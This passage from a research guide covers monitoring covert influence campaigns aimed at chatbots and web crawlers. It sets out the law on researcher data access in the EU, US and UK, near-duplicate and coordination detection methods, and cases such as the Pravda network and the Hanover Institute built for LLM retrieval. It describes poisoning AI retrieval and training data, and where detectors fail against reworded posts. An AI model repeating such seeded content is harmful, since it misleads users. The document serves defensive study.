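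The GDPR relaxes some duties for research. A monitor that collects data from a platform would normally have to inform the people concerned, which could alert a campaign. Article 14 lifts this duty where notice would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but the monitor must then protect people by other means, such as a public notice about the project. Article 89 requires safeguards such as replacing names with codes where the research allows it. A team can usually run its comparisons on coded accounts and store the key separately until it has to decide whether to name anyone. Naming someone also raises the risk of a defamation claim.

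The GDPR applies to an American university that monitors how people in the EU behave online, even if the university has no office there. The United States has no comparable general federal privacy law, and state laws such as California's mostly regulate businesses and exempt much publicly available information.

### Copying text and video

Copyright matters because a monitor has to copy a video or an article to analyse it. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Both require lawful access to the work.

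Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research and keep the copies to verify their results. Rightholders cannot remove this permission by contract, so Article 3 is the natural basis for a university's archive of campaign videos. Anyone can rely on Article 4, including AI developers and commercial monitoring firms, but rightholders can opt out, using machine-readable means for online content. A covert campaign that wants crawlers to read its pages has little reason to opt out, but a platform or newspaper that hosts a copy may do so.

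Neither exception lets a monitor publish the whole collection. The monitor can publish its counts, page addresses and short quotations, and let reviewers check the stored copies under controlled conditions. American law has no exception for text mining and relies on fair use instead. Federal appeals courts held in 2014 and 2015 that scanning millions of books for a search tool was fair use, which is encouraging for a monitor that searches many texts for one claim. But fair use depends on the facts of each case, so a monitor can't be as sure in advance that it applies.

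### Scraping in the United States

American law gives researchers no general right to platform data, so the legal question is what action a platform can take against someone who scrapes its public pages.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database had not broken the Act, because he was allowed into the database, even though his purpose was improper. The test is therefore whether a person is allowed access, whatever their purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The court found that hiQ had probably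 not acted without authorisation, because the profiles were open to everyone.

The trial court later found, however, that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Breach of contract is therefore the greater risk for a monitor, especially one that has clicked "I agree" to open an account.

Platforms have since lost three such cases in the federal trial court for northern California. In January 2024 a judge rejected Meta's claim against Bright Data, a firm that sells scraping services, because Meta's terms did not bar collection while logged out. In March another judge dismissed X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had used a scraping tool to study hate speech on X. He found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

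The third case, X's suit against Bright Data, went furthest. Judge William Alsup held that X could not use its terms of service to give itself what amounted to copyright in its users' public posts, Courthouse News reported. Rub, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, distinguishes the case from the two earlier defeats, which depended on particular circumstances or were relatively easy. Alsup's reasoning would protect almost anyone who copies public posts, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

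The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal against CCDH on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled when the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports CCDH in the case, last updated its account. X argues that the research cost it millions of dollars. If a platform could recover such losses for a breach of its terms, few universities would risk publishing results from scraped data.

In August 2026 the same court lifted an order Amazon had obtained to keep the AI agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, from visiting Amazon's site on customers' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court did so because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. That reasoning could help monitors who ask volunteers to install a tool that records the posts or chatbot answers they see. But the ruling concerned a preliminary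 order against a shopping agent, and it leaves contract claims open.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the DSA became law, so it has no equivalent of Article 40. The Online Safety Act 2023 only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to share information with independent researchers who study online safety, but it gives researchers no access until ministers make those regulations. Research on covert political persuasion may also not clearly qualify as online safety research, because online safety in British law mostly concerns illegal content and the protection of children.

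British copyright law is closer to the EU's. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot override this right. The UK also kept an amended form of the GDPR, whose research provisions generally stop applying if someone uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. A team that studies coordination and also reports accounts to a platform for removal should therefore separate these activities and find another legal basis for the reporting.

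### Platforms and AI developers

A platform can examine its own service without relying on Article 40 of the DSA. It can see login addresses, devices, deleted posts and payments for advertising, which together reveal a common operator far better than public posts do. In the EU it can usually rely on its legitimate interest in keeping the service secure, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections. Sharing the evidence is harder, because the GDPR requires a lawful basis for each disclosure and the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to give outsiders the contents of private messages.

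AI developers can search their own crawls, training corpora and retrieval logs, but they have fewer legal routes than a university to data on other companies' platforms. Their commercial interest excludes them from Article 40, and the copyright exception for scientific research does not cover their ordinary business. They have to buy data, negotiate access or scrape at their own risk. An independent university could obtain the platform data and search a developer's corpus for matching text, provided its agreement with the developer lets it publish the result.

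### What state monitors may do

France has one of the few state services dedicated to finding foreign influence campaigns online, VIGINUM, which published the early account of the Pravda network. A decree of July 2021 set it up under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, and a second decree, in December 2021, authorised it to automatically collect publicly accessible content from online platforms. VIGINUM may not use facial recognition or identify people by their voices, and an ethics and scientific committee follows its work.

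VIGINUM's remit is limited to operations that involve a foreign state or other foreign actor and spread plainly false or misleading claims. The spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated, and it must threaten France's fundamental interests. The Pravda network fits this description well. The remit does not cover a French company that secretly pays creators to praise its products, or a foreign government that hides its sponsorship of accurate articles. Such campaigns are left to consumer and media regulators or to outside researchers.

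In the United States, the First Amendment limits what officials may do about speech more than what they may read. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits collection by barring federal agencies from keeping records of how individuals exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises them or the records fall within the scope of law enforcement. A database of Americans who post a given political message would be hard to justify under that rule, while a list of domains that a foreign government runs would be much easier.

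*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned the next step, in which officials ask platforms to remove posts. Two states and five social media users argued that federal agencies had pressured platforms into censorship. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they could not show that the government had caused their alleged harm. It did not decide how to distinguish persuasion from coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided the same year, the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. An agency that shares evidence of a foreign network with a platform therefore acts lawfully as long as it doesn't threaten the platform.

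Federal monitoring has nevertheless shrunk, more for political reasons than legal ones. President Trump signed an order against federal censorship on his first day in office in January 2025, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation.

### Pressure on researchers

The US government has also acted against private groups abroad. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, whom it accused of organised efforts to make American platforms censor and demonetise American viewpoints. Four of them lead private groups: Imran Ahmed of CCDH; Clare Melford of GDI, which tested chatbots on data voids; and the two directors of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped to create the DSA.

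GDI called the measure an authoritarian attack on free speech, and HateAid called it an act of repression. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, went to court, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Each side accuses the other of censorship. The government's accusation has some basis, since GDI rates news sites for advertisers and a poor rating can cost a site income. But it concerns what the groups recommend, so it isn't evidence that they collected data unlawfully, and it applies poorly to a study that only counts copies of a text.

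Congress has applied pressure too. In January 2026 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X and called it a secret censorship decision. Marsh and Seiling object that the data access part of the decision covers only posts anyone can already see, not private back-end data as the committee claimed. The publication also helped researchers, who could then read the Commission's reasons in detail.

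None of this makes monitoring illegal, but it makes it more expensive. X's suit against CCDH is in its fourth year, although CCDH won in the trial court. A small group has to budget for lawyers before it publishes, and one with foreign staff in the United States has to consider their immigration status. Legal advice, a written protocol and a record of how each page was collected cost much less than a lawsuit, and they help defend the findings if someone disputes them.

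### An example: 5,000 videos and their sponsors

Suppose a university team suspects that a hidden sponsor has given creators a script about an election. The team wants transcripts of 5,000 public videos on a very large platform and the creators' sponsorship data.

In the EU, the team would first complete its data protection assessment and send the platform a request under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. In the request, the team would name the risk to elections, disclose its funding and explain why it needs 5,000 videos. If the platform shows captions to the public, the team can ask for them. Otherwise, it can copy the videos and transcribe the sound itself under the research exception in copyright law. Under the Commission's interpretation, the team may also start scraping before the platform replies.

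Sponsorship labels such as "paid partnership" are public, and a very large platform must include posts that creators declare as commercial in its advertising repository. If the platform runs a marketplace where brands hire creators, the team could apply under Article 40(4) for its non-public records of those deals. The team would have to show that the records are necessary for its research, and the platform would probably object that they contain trade secrets. If an agency hired the creators by email and paid them by bank transfer, the platform may have no record of the deal, and Article 40 doesn't apply to the agency.

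An American team would depend on the platform's voluntary research programme or on scraping. YouTube's ordinary software interface lets users download a video's captions only if they have editing rights to the video, while TikTok's research interface has offered approved academics automatic transcripts. Scraping is safest when the team stays logged out. The team can also use Article 40(12) from the United States if the videos it studies bear on risks in the EU, but not for a study of only congressional races.

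A British team is in much the same position but has a firmer copyright exception. It too can invoke Article 40(12) for research on EU risks, but a study that concerns only a British election would probably not qualify.

| What the team wants | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of public videos | Right of access under Article 40(12), or scraping | Voluntary programmes, or scraping at some contract risk | Voluntary programmes, or scraping at some contract risk |
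| Public sponsorship labels | Same routes, plus the advertising repository | Visible on the videos | Visible on the videos |
| The platform's own records of brand deals | Possible under Article 40(4), after about four months or more | Closed unless the platform agrees | Closed unless the platform agrees or ministers make regulations that cover them |
| Contracts and payments outside the platform | Closed | Closed | Closed |

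Only the data in the last row would prove who paid. The team can still ask the creators for their own briefs and contracts, which they may share unless a confidentiality clause forbids it. One brief that matches the wording of several hundred videos would be stronger evidence of a common sponsor than the transcripts alone.

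## Finding websites written for crawlers

A campaign's websites are the easiest part of it to examine because anyone can open them. Most websites with a lot of text and few readers are harmless, so a monitor should start with the checks that take the least effort and drop a site once an ordinary explanation fits. The steps, in order, are to find candidate sites, compare how much they publish with how many readers they have, look for copied text, map shared infrastructure, look for features aimed at machines, and search for documents that name the sponsor.

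### Candidates, output and audience

A monitor can find candidate sites by asking several chatbots about subjects that few websites cover and recording the domains the chatbots cite. It can also collect the sites that Wikipedia articles use as references, or search new domain registrations for names that sound like local newspapers or institutes. All of these methods also find innocent sites. For example, a chatbot may cite a hobbyist's site because nobody else has written about the question.

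The next step is to measure how much a site publishes and how many people visit it. Sitemaps often include dates, so a monitor can measure output without opening every page. Audience is harder to measure because only the owner sees the server logs. Web analytics firms sell traffic estimates, but these are unreliable for small sites.

News aggregators, which automatically republish other outlets' articles, and search spam sites can also publish a lot for few readers. But they earn money from ads or sales, so their owners have little reason to keep publishing without an audience. If a site has no ads, nothing to sell and hardly any readers, someone is probably paying for it for another reason. A small think tank also fits that description, but it usually publishes only a few reports a month and names its staff.

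Knowing where a site's visitors come from also helps. According to web analytics in Channel 24's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, Claude supplied almost 10% of referrals to News Pravda, a site in the Pravda network, in the last quarter of 2025. That share is high partly because few people reach the site any other way. ChatGPT sent more than 88,000 visits to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, in the same quarter, but these were a tiny part of RT's traffic. Chatbot referrals come from retrieval, so they are not evidence about training.

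### Copied text

The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, which form about 6.5 trillion possible pairs. That is too many to compare one by one, but near-duplicate search finds the similar pairs without examining most of the others.

The program first cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. The sentence "The minister sold the old harbour to a bank" has seven three-word shingles, beginning with "the minister sold" and "minister sold the". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

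J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If another sentence has "airport" instead of "harbour", three of its seven shingles are different. The two sentences then share four of their ten distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.4. In a 500-word article, the same change would leave the similarity at about 0.99.

MinHash replaces each text's shingles with a short signature. A hash function gives every shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for that shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Each shingle that appears in either of two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts' minimums match only if the shingle with that number appears in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With a hundred hash functions, each text gets a signature of a hundred numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures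 match estimates the texts' similarity.

Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still 6.5 trillion pairs. Banding solves this. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and keeps only the pairs that agree on at least one whole band, which it can find by sorting. If two texts have similarity *s*, they agree on a given band with probability s^r and on none of the bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The program therefore finds the pair with probability

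P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

For r = 5 and b = 20, this gives:

- at s = 0.8, s^5 ≈ 0.328 and P ≈ 1 − 0.672^20 ≈ 0.9996
- at s = 0.4, s^5 ≈ 0.010 and P ≈ 1 − 0.9898^20 ≈ 0.19

The search catches nearly all close copies and ignores most loosely similar texts. The monitor then calculates the exact similarity of each pair found, so a false match wastes only a little time, but no later step recovers a missed pair. To catch looser copies, the monitor can use 25 bands of four numbers. This raises the chance of catching a pair at s = 0.4 from 19% to 48%, but produces many more pairs to check.

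Copying is often innocent. Newspapers print the same agency reports, companies send one press release to hundreds of sites, and aggregators copy by design. Honest publishers normally credit their source, so a monitor should record who published first and whether later publishers credited the source.

A translation shares almost no shingles with its original, so the chance of a match is close to zero however the monitor sets the bands. Thorough rewording has much the same effect. Embedding search can find both translations and reworded copies. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If the model is multilingual, a Serbian translation gets a vector similar to that of its Russian original. The monitor can then take any article and look up its nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar vectors.

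But two reporters who cover the same fire independently will also produce neighbouring vectors. Embedding search shows that two texts cover the same subject, and the monitor needs other evidence that one was derived from the other. Good evidence would be a shared invented detail, a shared mistranslated name, or a publication delay of a few minutes that recurs across hundreds of articles.

### Infrastructure, machine features and documents

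Two sites can copy from each other without having the same owner. To look for a common operator, a monitor compares the sites' registration times, registrars, server addresses, security certificates, page templates and the account numbers of analytics or advertising services in the page code. Matching server addresses or registration times are weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated sites share a server at a cheap hosting company, and a web design agency may register several clients' domains on one day. A shared analytics account is much stronger evidence, because it usually means the same operator or at least the same contractor.

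Features aimed at machines include a robots.txt file that allows AI crawlers by name, headlines phrased like questions to a chatbot, blocks of questions and answers, and an llms.txt file, which is a plain-text guide to the site for language models. The llms.txt format was proposed in 2024 to help models use a site while they answer, so the file is stronger evidence of an attempt to reach models through retrieval than through training. All these features are also common in ordinary search marketing, and some website software creates the files automatically. By themselves, they show only that an owner wants machines to find the site.

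Contracts, official filings, leaked files and an agency's own sales pages can show who paid for a website and why. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how Market Brew, a search and AI modelling company, built nine pro-Israel websites so that AI platforms would take in their content, then tested the sites on a simulated AI platform. An account like this is far better evidence of a site's purpose than any feature of its pages. Documents can still mislead, because a contract may cover unrelated work and an agency may exaggerate its results to keep a client.

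### The Pravda network

The Pravda network stands out first for its volume. Katharina Bews, a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analysed the network's German site, which has run since June 2023. According to Centrum.cz, she found more than 800,000 articles in three years, but an average of only 100 a day in June 2026. The three-year average is about 730 a day, so output has probably fallen sharply. A monitor should count articles by month, because a site can publish far fewer articles than before and still be part of an active network.

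Bews found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels, some belonging to Russian state media and others to accounts with names like "Chancellor's Daddy". A commercial aggregator could have similar sources, but it would want readers, and the Pravda sites are barely usable. The German site also carries invented stories, faked photographs and translation errors. According to the American Sunlight Project, the network targets countries as different as Niger, Japan, Serbia and Canada, which would be an odd choice for a business that depends on advertising.

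Shingle search can match articles on the German site with German-language Telegram posts, but a monitor needs embedding search to connect the Serbian and Japanese versions of the same post. VIGINUM's 2024 analysis used infrastructure as further evidence, linking early sites in the network through a shared server and a common page design.

Nearly every news site has a sitemap, so a sitemap on a Pravda domain is not evidence of intent. But with complete sitemaps, a monitor could count the network's articles instead of estimating the number from a sample, and could use the listed addresses to search Common Crawl.

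Centrum.cz names the network's founder and operator as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a web developer from Crimea who has worked in search engine optimization. Its source is the EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals who advise Western governments. Identifying Shevchenko doesn't show who pays him, and his background leaves some doubt about the network's aim, because a search specialist might build sites for crawlers without thinking of language models. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, which relays NewsGuard's research, dates the network to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. If the operators want to influence chatbots, they probably adopted that aim later.

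### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that presents itself as an American research institute on antisemitism and Israel. According to a Guardian count cited in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026), it published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August 2026, including 73 on two days. A researcher who wrote one 4,500-word report a week would need more than two years to produce that much.

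A new institute might put a backlog online all at once, so the burst alone doesn't prove much. A copy of Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *We Measured the Same Antisemitic Conspiracy in Search and in the Feed* (2026) is dated 26 June and marked as updated on 6 August, so some reports may have existed weeks before the burst. But a publisher can print any date on a page, so a monitor should look for archived copies before relying on the printed date.

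The reports share phrases and references that a search for near-duplicate documents would miss. The Guardian found one 2022 study cited 454 times across 88 reports, and the phrase "a party to the events" in 55 reports. That phrase adds only three shared shingles to reports of about 4,500 words, so it barely changes their Jaccard similarity. A monitor has to search separately for such repetition across a site, though a strict house style could explain some of it.

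Almost every title on the site is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* also notes that the site has an llms.txt file. The June report uses questions as subheadings and ends with a list of frequently asked questions. But it also has a newsletter sign-up box, which is of no use to a crawler, so the site may well be meant for both people and machines.

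Detection software classified most of the text as AI-written. 404 Media tested three articles with Pangram, which rated everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* describes a test of 12 articles with GPTZero, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Gizmodo, in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, could not independently confirm the finding. AI writing would explain the speed, but many honest businesses also use it.

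The site lists no researchers or address, and the Guardian found no legal entity behind the institute. Hanover says the site omits names because the subject attracts harassment. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the apparent lack of a legal entity.

However, the June report names its sponsor in a notice at the foot of the page. According to the notice, Piro, a New York media company, distributes the material for Havas Media Germany on behalf of LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute also describes itself as government-funded and declines to call itself independent. Readers who scroll to the bottom can see the notice, but it may not reach a model because text extraction tends to remove page footers.

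The evidence of Piro's intent comes mainly from its marketing. Responsible Statecraft quotes Piro's website on content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", which Piro sells as "AI Story Optimization". Co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the work for Israel was to put accurate, sourced facts into the public record. The agreement that Piro filed doesn't mention influencing AI. Piro very likely tried to influence chatbot answers, given the design of the site and what Piro sells. There is much less evidence that it also had training data in mind.

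Press reports give two figures, $100,000 in Politico and $900,000 in Responsible Statecraft, which refer to separate work orders. The Siasat Daily's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* repeats both. Piro attached the larger order, dated 30 April, to its foreign-agent filing of 2 June, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The order covers a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", allots $400,000 to video production, and doesn't mention Hanover. Piro declared on 2 June that it had received nothing so far, although Responsible Statecraft writes that it "has received" the $900,000.

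The other order, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative", fits the website much better. The Jerusalem Post dates it to 20 July and puts its value at $100,000, in two monthly instalments. 404 Media gives the date as 20 June and describes the money as paid. July is more likely, because Piro notified the department of an additional order on 29 July. The Jerusalem Post also reports that the filings don't tie either order exclusively to Hanover or show that anyone paid the full amounts. A careful monitor would write that Piro disclosed orders worth $1 million, of which the $100,000 order most closely matches Hanover's work.

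The filings also need checking against the site. Hanover claims to file every report with the Justice Department, but the numbering of Piro's informational materials in the department's list had reached only 38 by 14 August, when the Guardian's count was 124. Either some filings contain several reports or Piro had fallen behind.

*Piro Promotes Israel Government Ad Agency's US Push* (2026), a 5 June article in the trade publication O'Dwyer's, covered Piro's hiring for Israel's campaign. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Registration Statement* (2026), Piro had listed websites among its planned channels, with their addresses "to be determined". Anyone monitoring the register could have started searching for pages with Piro's name two months before the burst of 124 reports.

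### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked files can reveal sites that a monitor would never have picked out, but they mix finished work with plans. The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Russian PR firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its influence campaigns. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen leaked files, including one titled "Projects 2026" that lists eight projects. Bloomberg obtained 73 SDA documents, and InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays Bloomberg's findings.

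| Project | What the documents describe | What reporters established |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style sites | Reference sites for several countries, including one with false claims about Armenia's prime minister | At least three sites existed before their hosting company blocked them |
| Invented think tank | A site in English, with German, French and Spanish versions planned | The World Center for Strategic Studies, registered on 30 March 2026, carried analyses without named authors |
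| German knowledge base | About 200,000 pages and hundreds of edits a month | No confirmed count of pages on the public web |
| Armenian news outlet | Use of the site erevan.one to influence the June election | The site published a horoscope similar to one in the leaked files |

The figure of 200,000 pages shows why the last two columns must stay separate. InternetUA describes the pages as planned, while Laine and colleagues quote a file reporting that the database already held more than 200,000. Both may be right, because a page in a database isn't necessarily on the web. Lautman adds in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* that the documents set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems through fake content. These quotas show what managers wanted, but a monitor would still have to find the pages to know what the staff delivered.

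The SDA also has a reason to exaggerate in its reports to officials. One leaked file claims more than 86 million views for a false story about the Ukrainian president. Many of the files don't name an author, so Laine and colleagues often could not tell whether a plan came from the SDA, the Russian presidential administration or someone else.

The horoscope suggests a better way to confirm output, which is to search the web for near-duplicates of each leaked draft. A close match with a page published after the draft was written would show that the plan went ahead, if the draft had not been public in the meantime. A match with an earlier page could mean that the SDA had only collected someone else's article.

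### Signals visible before the sponsor was known

| Signal | Pravda network | Hanover Institute | World Center for Strategic Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output far above audience | Visible | High output visible, audience unknown | Not reported |
| Copied text | Visible, from Telegram and state media | Repeated phrases and references | Not reported |
| Shared infrastructure | Visible across many sites | None reported | Not reported |
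| Features for machines | Sitemaps, which are common | Question titles and llms.txt | Not reported |
| No named authors | Mostly republished posts | Visible | Visible |
| Source that identified the people behind it | Outside investigators | The site's footer and public filings | A leak |

Volume, copying and shared infrastructure work well for detecting a network like Pravda. A monitor can find all three without knowing who runs the sites, and together they are hard to explain innocently. In Hanover's case, the filed copy of the June report already carried the sponsor notice on 7 August, one day after the burst of publishing began. Reading the footer and checking the register would have taken a few minutes, so with a single polished site it makes sense to do both before any text analysis.

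The unsigned analyses were the only feature of the World Center for Strategic Studies that might have attracted a monitor's attention, and many small think tanks publish unsigned work. Without the leak, a monitor would have had little reason to examine it rather than any other new policy website.

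## Finding coordinated accounts, comments and forum posts

A monitor can rarely tell from one comment or forum post whether someone paid for it. The post usually shows only an account name, a time and a text, whereas a website has a registration date, a server and sometimes a footer that names its sponsor. The monitor therefore has to compare many accounts and look for groups that behave suspiciously alike.

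### The standard method

The usual framework comes from Pacheco and colleagues. As Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain in *TeleTwin* (2026), it builds networks of accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar. A common version has six steps:

1. Choose a behavioural trace, such as the links that accounts share, their phrases, their images or their posting times.
2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each link (or phrase, or image).
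3. Give rare links more weight, since thousands of strangers may share one newspaper article but few share the same obscure page. A typical weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of rows, which is 0 if two accounts have nothing in common and 1 if their rows match in proportion.
5. Work out how similar accounts would be by chance, and set a threshold above that.
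6. Connect the pairs above the threshold and extract the clusters.

For two accounts with weighted entries aᵢ and bᵢ, the cosine similarity is

cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

Suppose a table has 1,000 accounts. Half of them shared links 1 and 2, which lead to popular news stories, while only ten shared link 3 and only ten shared link 4. With base-10 logarithms, each popular link has a weight of 0.3 and each obscure one has a weight of 2.

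| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Account B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Account C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A has two links in common with B and two with C. Without weights, both pairs have a similarity of 2/√(4 × 2) ≈ 0.71. With weights, A and B score 8/(2.86 × 2.83) ≈ 0.99, while A and C score 0.15.

One obscure link in common is weak evidence that A and B are coordinated, because the ten accounts that shared link 3 form 45 pairs. If accounts picked links at random, the expected number of pairs with both obscure links in common would be 45 × (10/1,000) × (9/999) ≈ 0.004, so A and B are worth investigating. But if the table had 1,000 such links, about 1,900 pairs would have at least two in common by chance.

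The monitor should set the threshold from the whole table of accounts and links. It can shuffle the links among the accounts many times, without changing how many links each account posted or how many times each link was posted. A pair's coordination score is the amount by which its real similarity exceeds its similarity in the shuffled data. Shuffling also breaks up shared interests, so two fans of the same football club will score well above chance even if they aren't coordinating. Shuffling only among accounts that post about the same subject in the same language helps with this.

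If A matches B and B matches D, a simple clustering program puts all three in one group, even if A and D have nothing in common. A group in which most pairs match is better evidence of coordination, but someone still has to read the posts.

### How well detectors do against reworded posts

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five detectors on invented campaigns, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. A language model then wrote fictional campaigns for groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. In one setting, the researchers added the invented channels to the real Telegram data, where each published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one or four posts with the campaign's message. In the other, they added them to a simulation in which a language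 model played 100 of the real channels.

For each pair of channels, the detectors counted matching posts and divided the count by √(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the two channels' post counts. This works like the unweighted cosine above. Without that division, large news channels ranked highest, because they cover the same events and inevitably publish many similar posts.

The table shows the results on real data. AUC is the chance that a campaign channel scores higher than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

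| Detector | What counts as a match | Best conditions | Harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Same address within an hour | Common link: 1.00 | No common link: about chance |
| Timing | Posts in the same two-minute slots | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
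| Similar wording | Overlapping words within six hours | Reworded, with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Similar embeddings within six hours | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning was clearly the best method. It found campaigns that mixed English and Russian as easily as single-language ones, so it is useful against networks that translate their material.

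The 0.87 and 0.94 in the last row make the detector look better than it is. In those quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, where each channel made the claim in its own voice, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones. It would raise about 32 false alarms among 195 ordinary channels to catch eight campaign channels, and the ratio gets worse where campaigns are rarer.

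The false alarm rate also varied by type of channel. In the hardest campaign, the detector flagged 30% of the channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 29% of those that aggregate open-source intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The wording detector had a different bias. During the war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Such a program treats channels that relay the same news agencies as coordinated. A monitor that doesn't check its errors by political group could accuse one side of running campaigns simply because that side's outlets have fewer sources.

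In the simulation, every detector failed. The meaning detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, and catching 80% of the campaign channels meant flagging more than half of the 120 ordinary ones. The main cause was that the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones. The extra cover posts mattered less. Campaign channels in the simulation published about 45 a day instead of ten, which reduced the message to 8% of their output, but the detector did much better on the quiet campaigns in real data, where the message made up 9%. The failure therefore reflects the simulation more than Telegram today, although channels on real platforms may become more alike as more people write with language models.

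The simulation also showed that people persuaded by a campaign can be mistaken for its members. In two of the runs, 15 ordinary channels began to repeat a campaign's message in their own words after seeing it, and 11 such channels were among the false alarms in each run.

The detectors would probably do worse at finding corpus seeding than they did in these tests. The campaign posts appeared within six hours of each other, and the detectors compared posts only within that window. Web crawls collect text over months, so a monitor needs a much longer window, which produces more accidental matches.

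### Crude repetition on X

Many coordinated accounts post the same text without rewording it. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. The accounts behind these posts included 1,065,150 that wrote mainly in Chinese. The researchers called a text coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts.

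This simple rule caught 734,173 accounts, or 68.9%. It worked only because the researchers first removed emoji, links, user names and spaces from the posts. After this cleaning, the most common text appeared in 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before.

X had suspended 96.8% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22.0% in a sample of the others. That supports the method, but X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts and may have relied on the same repetition, so the suspensions may not be fully independent evidence. The rule also flagged 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts over one month. Some of those accounts probably belong to people who repeatedly post the same greetings or contest entries.

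Political claims made up 0.038% of the coordinated accounts' posts, while money offers, pleasantries and meaningless fragments were far more common. A monitor that finds a large cluster on a social platform should therefore expect spam and look for a political or AI-related purpose only if the content suggests one. Timing can also mislead. A surge in November 2024 came two days after a deadly car attack in China, but the posts hardly mentioned the attack. They mentioned X's new rules for paying creators seven times as often as ordinary Chinese-language accounts did. Ichikawa and colleagues call this finding tentative because a change in X's language classifier might also explain the surge.

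The method misses reworded posts completely, so it can't show how common they are. Since it takes little compute, it makes sense to run it first and then compare the meanings of posts only for the accounts that remain.

### Real people with a central script

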